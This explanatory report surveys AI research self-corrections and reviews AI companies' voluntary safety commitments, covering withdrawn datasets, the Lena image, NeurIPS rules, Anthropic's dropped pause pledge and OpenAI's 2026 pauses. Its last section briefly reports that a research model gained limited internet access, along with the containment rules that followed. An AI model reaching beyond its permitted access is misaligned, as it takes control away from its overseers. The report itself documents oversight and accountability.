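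Four weeks later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling did not overturn Lin's decision, because appeals from her court go to a different appeals court. However, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as upholding the company's exclusion from military contracts.

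Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of commitment than Google's was, because Anthropic gave up a large contract and then risked losing other customers. It is much weaker evidence that a refusal prevents the use, because OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the break. OpenAI said its agreement included limits on the same two uses, but how much those limits restrict depends on the contract's wording and on who interprets it.

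### Predicting crime from a face

Researchers have also tried to stop a line of work by asking a publisher to refuse it. In 2020 Harrisburg University announced that its researchers had built a program to predict from a photo of someone's face whether they were a criminal, with "no racial bias". The announcement named Springer Nature, which reportedly planned to publish the paper in a forthcoming book (Hao, in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms*).

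On 23 June a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter against the paper. The letter soon had more than 1,000 signatures, and iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped* later reported over 1,500. The signers demanded that Springer Nature withdraw the paper, condemn the use of such methods, and promise not to publish similar studies, according to Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*.

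Their central objection was that criminal records show whom the police caught and the courts convicted, not who broke the law. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 adults, of whom 100 have stolen something. The police patrol the first more heavily and catch 60 thieves there, but only 20 in the second. If the residents differ in ancestry, a program trained on police photographs can learn to tell the two groups apart and rate faces from the first as three times as likely to be criminal, even though theft is equally common in both. The program could still do well on its test, because the test relies on the same records.

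Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. By its account, an editor had decided on 16 June to reject it and told the authors on 22 June, the day before the letter appeared. If so, the letter did not cause the rejection, though critics had been attacking the university's announcement since May. The reply dealt only with the first demand. In January 2021 another Springer Nature journal, *Scientific Reports*, published a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski that inferred people's political views from their faces. It raised a similar worry about reading hidden traits from a photograph, though it did not concern crime.

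One possible argument for open publication is that a bad paper does less damage in print, where others can refute it, than in a company's sales material. Kosinski has defended his own work as a warning about what face recognition can reveal. That defence is harder to make for the Harrisburg paper, because the group behind it presented their program as useful to the police. Refutation alone also seems not to end such work. Vice notes that machine learning researchers had condemned a similar study in 2017, but this did not deter the Harrisburg group.

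### The protein designers' commitments

Scientists now use AI to design new proteins for medicines and vaccines, but the same methods might help someone design a toxin. After a safety summit in October 2023, senior scientists in the field drew up commitments, which they published in March 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* quotes their promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse".

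The commitment to develop AI tools for protein science responsibly had 154 signers about a week after publication, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and the number later passed 170. Signers included David Baker, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes two specific duties: to report worrying research, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for biological dangers.

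The rule about suppliers is the most practical part. To make a protein designed on a computer, a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes it. A supplier can compare each DNA order with the sequences of known toxins and viruses and refuse suspicious orders. But AI may be able to design a protein that works like a toxin while having a different sequence, which a simple comparison could miss. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* gives the recommendations of a follow-up meeting in January 2025, which focused partly on improving screening to address this problem.

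Some researchers think it is a mistake to restrict the design research itself. The AI researcher Yann LeCun signed the commitments but argued that governments should instead control the machines that make proteins, DailyAI reports. Such controls would cover people who would never sign a pledge. They would work less well if published research lets people design proteins that screening cannot recognise, so both approaches are probably needed.

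The commitments count as "adopted", since the signers made them their own rules, but nobody has shown that they were "complied with". Rosetta Commons (2025) describes workshops and a survey of the community's views, which informed advice to the US government. These suggest that scientists kept discussing the subject, but they don't show whether signers changed suppliers or abandoned any projects.

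The pledge's early signers also included no researchers from Google DeepMind, an important developer that built the protein-structure program AlphaFold. When GeekWire asked about this, the company pointed to Google's AI principles. Eleven months later, Google removed from those principles the list of things it would not pursue, including technologies likely to cause overall harm. That change would not have affected a pledge the researchers had signed themselves.

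### Which kind of refusal lasted?

Company policies had the most practical effect, but it was hardest to predict whether they would last. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could keep theirs without losing much revenue, because other firms dominated sales to the police and two of the three left themselves room for related business. Google dropped its weapons policy after the military AI market grew and the government changed. When the appeals court ruled, Anthropic had kept its limits through months of direct government pressure, despite considerable losses.

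The individual pledges on weapons and proteins remain in place, but this is weak evidence of how signers behave, since they lose nothing by leaving their names on a list. Springer Nature's rejection of one paper was final, but it did not bind other editors.

The protein designers' pledge about buying DNA is the easiest pledge to check. Laboratories keep records of what they buy, so someone could ask the 170 or so signers which suppliers they used before and after March 2024, and compare their answers with those of similar scientists who did not sign.

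## What drove the corrections, and what did the lasting ones have in common?

Most of the people and organizations that corrected their own conduct have kept those corrections in place. ImageNet's website still offered only the reduced list of person categories in 2024, and Amazon has limited police use of its face recognition since 2020. Corrections that depended on other people were less successful. Researchers kept training models on face datasets that had been withdrawn, and few companies copied OpenAI's staged release.

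Two more cases, one about a photograph and the other about a conference's name, help to explain the difference. Neither change required anyone to give up data, sales or a scientific result, but both met resistance.

### The Lena photograph

In 1973 researchers at the University of Southern California scanned the top of the November 1972 *Playboy* centrefold to use as a test picture for image-processing programs. The scan showed the face and shoulders of Lena Forsén, a Swedish model. Other researchers copied it, and it became a standard test image.

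By the mid-1990s, several people had asked David Munson to ban the Lena image from the image-processing journal he edited for IEEE, a large professional body for engineers. In *A Note on Lena*, Munson (1996) sympathised with the argument that researchers should not use material from a magazine that some people consider degrading to women. But he reserved censorship for extreme cases, worried about what editors would have to ban next, and had found that even feminists disagreed about the picture. He asked authors to choose another image when it would serve equally well. Three papers in one 1999 issue of the journal still used Lena.

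Publishers began to act in 2018, when *A note on the Lena image* in *Nature Nanotechnology* asked authors for alternatives to the picture. From July 2019, the optics society SPIE refused new papers with the picture unless the authors had a convincing scientific reason to use it. SPIE also doubted that a small scan from 1970s equipment was still a good test. In a 2019 documentary, Forsén said it was time she retired from tech.

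The IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting papers with the picture on 1 April 2024, 28 years after Munson's editorial. IEEE's author guide, *Improve Your Graphics*, cites Forsén's wishes and IEEE's commitment to an inclusive culture. Her request probably mattered, because her appearances as a guest at imaging conferences in 1997 and 2015 had let defenders assume she didn't mind. But IEEE took more than four years to follow it, and by then other publishers had shown that a ban was workable.

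Some researchers still object to the ban. Aleksandr Romanov, who teaches at HSE University in Moscow, argues in the Communications of the ACM piece *In Memory of Lenna* that it is hypocritical, given what popular culture now accepts, and calls it an example of cancel culture.

### The conference formerly known as NIPS

Until 2018 NeurIPS was abbreviated as NIPS, which is slang for nipples and a slur against Japanese people. *What's in a name?* (Witten, Fertig and colleagues, 2018) describes lewd T-shirts at the 2017 conference and a pre-conference event called TITS. In March 2018 professors and students at Johns Hopkins University asked the board for a new name.

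The NIPS board asked people who had attended in the previous five years whether to change the conference's name. Packt's *NIPS finally sheds its sexist name for NeurIPS* reports that about 30% of respondents supported a change. Of the 294 women who replied, 130 were in favour and 117 against. One woman, quoted in Quartz's *From ISIS to NIPS how organizations handle unfortunate acronyms*, thought renaming the meeting over an adolescent joke would treat her as a woman first and a scientist second. Other researchers feared people would no longer recognise the conference.

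In October the board kept the old name, as Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018) reported. The board said the poll had shown no clear consensus and produced no well-regarded alternative. Witten and colleagues objected that the poll left out people the culture had already driven away. They also argued that one person's sense of exclusion should count for more than another's attachment to a familiar name.

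The decision lasted less than four weeks. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, started a petition that nearly 2,000 people signed, according to Gizmodo's *‘NIPS’ AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests Over Gross Acronym*. Synced's *Name Flip-Flop* (2018) reports that researchers threatened a boycott and that a sponsor, Recursion Pharma, withdrew its support. Meanwhile, a doctoral student, Peter Henderson, had bought the address neurips.com and offered to give it to the board.

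On 16 November the board adopted "NeurIPS", a name its poll had not included. The protest put pressure on the board, and Henderson's suggestion answered the board's objection that no good alternative existed. The two came within a few weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

### Fourteen cases compared

The table compares these two cases with the main ones from earlier sections. "Time" is the time from the first prominent criticism to the change, and "cost" is the cost to everyone who was supposed to change.

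| Correction | Who raised the alarm | Time | Cost | Did a gatekeeper enforce it? | Could outsiders check? | Substitute | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's person categories cut | Its makers, then Crawford and Paglen | 18 months | Users lose comparability | No | Yes | Corrected version | Adopted |
| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrawn | Harvey and LaPlace, then the press | Days, for MS-Celeb-1M | Users lose a benchmark | No | Yes, by reading papers | Other faces taken without consent | Adopted |
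| LAION-5B withdrawn and cleaned | Stanford researchers | Same day, then 8 months for a clean version | Months offline | No | The new list, but not old copies | Clean version | Adopted |
| GPT-2 released in stages | OpenAI | Before release | 9 months' delay | No | Yes | Smaller models | Adopted by a few |
| Code shared with papers | Researchers | About 1 year | Some work | No, only requested | Yes | None needed | Complied with |
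| Separate NeurIPS impact statement | Researchers | About 2 years | A few paragraphs | Yes | Yes | A checklist, later | Complied with for 1 year |
| NeurIPS checklist | Researchers | About 1 year | A form | Yes, but not the answers | Partly | None needed | Complied with |
| Model cards | Researchers | 4 years to reach 43% of models on Hugging Face | Under an hour, without new tests | No | The card, but not what it omits | None needed | Complied with in form |
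| Face classifiers made more accurate | Buolamwini and Gebru | About 7 months | Engineering work | No | Yes, by repeating the test | Improved product | Effective for one task |
| Limits on face recognition for police | Outside critics | About 2 years | Few lost sales | No | Barely | Other suppliers | Adopted, compliance disputed |
| Google's weapons pledge | Employees | Months | Low at first, then rising | No | Partly | Other contractors | Adopted, dropped in 2025 |
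| Anthropic's two military limits | Anthropic | Not applicable | A $200 million contract | No | Partly | OpenAI | Adopted, kept under pressure |
| Lena picture barred | Readers of journals | At least 28 years | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Any other picture | Adopted, compliance not counted |
| NIPS renamed | Johns Hopkins academics | 8 months | Signs, logo, website | Yes | Yes | "NeurIPS" | Complied with for 8 years |

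Nobody has shown that any of these corrections is "durable" on the five-step scale. The new conference name has lasted longest without dispute, but changing a name is easier than measuring whether women feel more welcome.

### Outside exposure and legal risk

Outside exposure best explains why people acted quickly. The companies that *Gender Shades* named soon narrowed their error gaps, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had wider ones. Peng and colleagues report that after Harvey and LaPlace's investigation, the makers of two more datasets, VGGFace2 and Brainwash, withdrew them.

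But those withdrawals are also the best counterexample, since exposure did not stop hundreds of papers from using the faces the following year. A doctoral student who downloads a copy from a file-sharing site has much less to fear from newspapers than Microsoft does. Exposure therefore seems to work on the people critics can single out, and it often comes late. Peng and colleagues found that ethical concerns about Labeled Faces in the Wild and ImageNet surfaced more than a decade after their release. They suggest the delay may be due to commercial uses that became possible only later, and to changes in ethical standards and academic incentives.

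LAION-5B best supports the idea that legal risk drives corrections. Its makers took the dataset offline on the day they faced public evidence that it contained illegal images. The Lena picture is a good counterexample. In 1991 the journal *Optical Engineering* put it on its cover, and *Playboy* raised the question of copyright. The journal's editor, Thompson (1992), told readers that he had reached an understanding with the magazine and that authors were responsible for getting permission to use other people's material. *Playboy* chose to tolerate research use, and the picture stayed in journals for decades.

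A legal rule is also weak when nobody knows what it forbids. The law was clear for people who held LAION's images, but it is unclear whether ImageNet's licence restricts models trained on its images. The licence allows only non-commercial research, yet popular software libraries offer such models. A representative of one library, PyTorch, said in a discussion quoted by Peng and colleagues that using them commercially was "a subjective matter of comfort".

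### Low cost and gatekeepers

The evidence that easy corrections last is mixed. Changing the conference's name took a new logo, some signs and a website, and everyone soon used the new name. But researchers can download the corrected ImageNet for free, and Luccioni and Crawford found only one model that used it. The ImageNet example is imperfect, because switching makes results somewhat harder to compare with older work. The Lena image is a clearer counterexample, because researchers took decades to give it up even though Munson had pointed out that other pictures would often do just as well.

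High cost does not always undo a correction either. Anthropic has kept its limits on military use since losing a large contract, though only for months so far.

The Lena picture is also the best argument for gatekeepers. An author who ignored Munson's request in 1996 could still publish in his journal, but since April 2024 IEEE has refused papers that include the picture. Counting how often it appeared in IEEE publications before and after that date would test how much difference the rule made.

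Enforcement isn't always necessary, since code sharing rose at NeurIPS under a policy that nobody enforced. A requirement can also fail even when authors obey it, as the separate impact statement did when the conference dropped it after a year. Journals and boards can also delay a correction. Munson refused to ban the picture, and the NIPS board at first refused to change the name, so critics had to persuade a journal or a board before its power could help them.

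### Competition

Google's weapons pledge is the clearest case of a correction that competition may have undone, although the change of government is a rival explanation.

Anthropic is the counterexample, since it kept its limits even when a rival stepped in. The limits on police face recognition have also survived, but the companies faced little competitive pressure to drop them because they had few police sales to lose.

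Competition can support a correction. Customers want face software that makes fewer mistakes, so IBM and Microsoft had a commercial reason to fix the errors *Gender Shades* found. Among researchers, competition discourages teams from abandoning withdrawn datasets, because a team that gives up a common benchmark can't easily show that its method beats the others. The effect of competition seems to depend on whether the corrected practice puts people ahead of their rivals or behind them.

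### What the widely followed corrections share

None of the five explanations fits every case, but a combination fits better. The widely followed corrections were code sharing, the NeurIPS checklist, the model card format and the new conference name. In each case, anyone could see whether a person had complied, and complying took little effort and did not make anyone's results look worse.

Model cards fit this pattern. Anyone can see that a model has no card, but only someone who knows the model will notice that its card omits a limitation, and developers often leave limitations out.

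Substitutes also matter, but only if they are better than what they replace. A researcher who needs a test picture can use a photograph of vegetables, but the substitutes for Amazon's software and for MS-Celeb-1M continue the harm.

This explanation came from the same cases it explains, so it will fit them better than new ones. One could test it by predicting which of the newest conference rules authors will follow, before anyone counts how many do.

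### What papers value and why researchers stay silent

Research on machine learning papers suggests why even easy corrections meet resistance. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, which came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts*. Annotators recorded which qualities each paper seemed to treat as valuable, and whether it connected the work to a need in society or mentioned possible harm.

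*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, gives these figures:

| What the annotators found | Share of 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 87% |
| Values building on past work | 79% |
| Values generalisation | 79% |
| Values efficiency | 73% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 72% |
| Values novelty | 63% |
| Does not mention any need in society | 71% |
| Makes a rigorous case that the work meets such a need | 3% |
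| Does not mention possible harm | 98% |

One of the other two papers discussed possible harm, and the other only mentioned it. The emphasis on performance, past work and numbers also helps explain why researchers keep using old benchmarks, which provide all three.

Highly cited papers show what the field rewards, which may differ from what its members care about. The sample also ends before 2020, when NeurIPS began to require a discussion of impact. Authors wrote about impact once it was required, which suggests that many had probably left it out earlier because nobody asked them to discuss it.

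An answer can still be very short. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026) compares statistical models and includes the current NeurIPS checklist. It answers the question about societal impact in a single line, stating that the work has no obvious or direct links to potential harms. That may well be true, but authors who had given the matter no thought could write the same line.

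Money may influence what researchers choose to study. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers received significantly more citations than academic ones, that collaborations between the two were growing, and that authors did not sufficiently disclose conflicts of interest. It assumes that industry ties lead researchers, knowingly or not, to choose commercially useful topics. Citation counts can't establish this, because companies may also hire the strongest researchers and give them more computing power. Birhane and colleagues also found increasingly close ties between highly cited papers and technology companies, but their data can't show what effect those ties had.

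Some researchers who do object are afraid to say so publicly. During the dispute over NIPS, students told Witten and colleagues that they could not openly support a new name because they feared retaliation from their advisers or other powerful people. Anandkumar told Gizmodo that many women had written to her about bullying, and that senior men had "commanded that they should not sign the petition". The Register (2018) found machine learning experts who thought the poll was unfair but would say so only privately. Most of these accounts come from the campaign's supporters and don't show how common the pressure was, but they suggest that more people supported the change than signed the petition.

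Others don't know there is a problem. Munson's informal polling suggested that most men in his field didn't know where the Lena picture came from. A clear notice can help people like that, but it won't help a student whose adviser has warned her not to complain. She needs a way to object anonymously, or a rule that doesn't depend on her objecting.

### How little these cases can prove

A correction counts as lasting here if the people it was aimed at mostly complied and still do. Four of the corrections relied on a gatekeeper's requirement and are at least two years old. The new conference name and the NeurIPS checklist lasted, as did the ban on the Lena image, assuming IEEE enforces it. The fourth, the separate impact statement, did not last.

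Three of the four gatekept corrections lasted, but four cases are too few to estimate precisely how often such corrections last in general. If we start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it with three successes and one failure, we get a Beta(4, 2) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 28% to 95%, so the true rate could be low enough that most gatekept corrections fail or high enough that nearly all of them last.

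The same calculation can be used to compare them with six corrections that asked other people to change but had no gatekeeper to enforce the change. Code sharing and the model card format succeeded, though counting code sharing as a success requires a generous reading of figures from 2019. The ImageNet cut, the two withdrawn face datasets and GPT-2's staged release did not succeed.

| | Lasted | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
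|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper required it | 3 of 4 | 28% to 95% |
| No gatekeeper enforced it | 2 of 6 | 10% to 71% |

The intervals overlap widely. These numbers give an 88% probability that corrections last more often when a gatekeeper requires them. But if the ban on Lena counts as a failure, because nobody has shown that authors obey it, the probability drops to 69%. The conclusion is only a reasonable guess, since reclassifying one case changes the probability this much.

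Even these figures imply too much certainty, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. Three of the four corrections that gatekeepers required come from a single conference, and one investigation led to the withdrawal of both face datasets. The gatekeepers may also have chosen requirements that authors would have accepted anyway.

The table covers famous cases, many of which became famous through press coverage, so it exaggerates the importance of outside exposure. Corrections that insiders made quietly, as the researcher behind HRT Transgender says he did, are mostly missing. The intervals do not account for this bias.

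The table also leaves out harmful practices that nobody challenged, which makes the field look better at correcting itself than it is. Unchallenged practices probably outnumber the quiet corrections, since leaving a practice alone takes no effort. But for withdrawn datasets, the table may make the field look worse than it is, because the most cited datasets are probably harder to retire than ordinary ones.

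## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments so far?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made several rounds of voluntary safety commitments, and they have mostly kept the easy and visible ones, such as publishing a safety policy. Outsiders can't tell whether they have kept many of the others. Four companies have weakened the most demanding commitment, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous. These commitments are public promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces. Nobody can penalize a company for breaking them the way a conference can reject the paper of an author who ignores its rules.

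### What the companies promised

| Began | Promise | Companies | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7, later 16 | Test models for dangers, protect weights, report limitations, mark AI-made pictures and audio |
| September 2023 | Companies' own safety frameworks | 12 by late 2025 | Say which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if the risks stay too high |
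| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) says the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it didn't apply to new models weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

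A safety framework is a company's policy for handling its models as they become more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes the one it published in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies also agreed to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks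 below those thresholds.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made the most recent promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have kept it.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

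Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and discussed their disagreements.

| Commitment | Average of all 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Apple |
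|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and pictures | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 14% |
| Study risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Attack own models to find dangers | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
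| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 13% |

OpenAI had the highest total and Apple the lowest, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights because they score Palantir at zero in one place and at 100% in another. The overall average rounds to 53% with either score.

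Even the 53% average somewhat overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and pictures because they made no models that produce either. Without those points, the average falls to about 50%. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum where they could share information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

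The scores depend on how the scorers read vague promises. For example, the companies promised to protect children without saying how. Meta earned the point for that promise by working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers at first agreed on 76% of decisions, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

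Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so these figures can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but probably would have done so anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better.

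### Why a zero can mean silence

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them.

Suppose two companies say nothing about how they protect their model weights. The first keeps them on isolated computers that 12 employees can use, and stays silent to avoid helping thieves. The second lets any engineer copy them to a laptop. Both score zero, though only the second has broken its promise to protect them.

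Scores can also be too high, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves and excluded leaks and news reports. But they did not accept every claim. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers awarded that point only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws, but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems.

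Companies could probably have disclosed more, even about security, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting weights. The 53% is best read as meaning that companies had published evidence of keeping about half of their promises. The share they actually kept could be higher or lower.

### Who published a safety framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing rules, Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices, and six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing similar.

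By late 2025, 60% of the signatories had clearly kept this promise, though many were slow to do so. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, at least seven months after the summit, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in July 2026.

A commitment to publish a framework is easy to meet, because the company decides what goes in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best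 existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more than they did.

Many frameworks also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word, because they use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Suppose one company promises to pause if its model gives correct instructions in more than 20% of tests on making a nerve agent, and another promises to consider a pause if the risk becomes "severe". An outsider with the test results could tell whether the first company had broken its promise. The second company could continue regardless of the results and say it had considered a pause.

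All 12 companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, though, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

The promise to stop is the hardest to check. It applies only when safeguards can't keep risk below a threshold, and the company sets that threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

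### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 grades, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
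| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

(One line of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below the institute's boundary for that grade.)

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. The experts also graded companies on things that few had promised, such as a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. No company got more than a D+ for that. The experts judged practices against an absolute standard, which they had to choose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral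 told Axios that the grading penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

The index compares companies with their own earlier promises. Its graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. These four companies received the highest grades, so the retreat can't be attributed to firms that never took safety seriously.

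### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can avoid breaking a safety commitment by revising it before it becomes inconvenient. Its conduct then always matches its current policy, but the public gets less than the company first offered. Counting such revisions as kept promises would be too lenient. Still, it would be unfair to treat every revision as a breach, because most companies said from the start that their frameworks would change, and some changes add safeguards. Google DeepMind's updated framework, for example, covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

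When a company changes a commitment without clearly explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether the change is a sensible correction or a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific with no clear justification. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its revision at length.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards the company had to have in place before its models reached certain abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which stated that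 the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

Anthropic says its policy worked as intended at least once. By May 2025, the company could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the third level of safeguards without waiting for proof. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

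On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists for each danger threshold, one of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the second list. It promises to follow that list only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

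Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, tests were less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

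Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing the rule before the rule required it to pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments and says it will grade its own progress. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

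In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. One of the Future of Life Institute's graders wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause could leave the field to less careful companies, but it also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Anthropic says it expected governments to be ready to act by the time the promise became very hard to keep, and they were not. That explanation is fair, but it means the promise depended on a condition that readers of the original policy could easily have missed. Every leading developer can also argue that the world is safer if it stays ahead. If they all do, nobody pauses, which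 is the outcome the original policy was meant to prevent.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. One was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The institute's graders had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in July, but the two judgements are compatible because the most careful of the nine may still not be careful enough.

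### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI had also made its framework more flexible. According to the Future of Life Institute's graders, the updated version lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave less cautiously. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group.

Yet OpenAI is the company that paused training in 2026, twice. On 18 August it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

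OpenAI described the rules it adopted afterwards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

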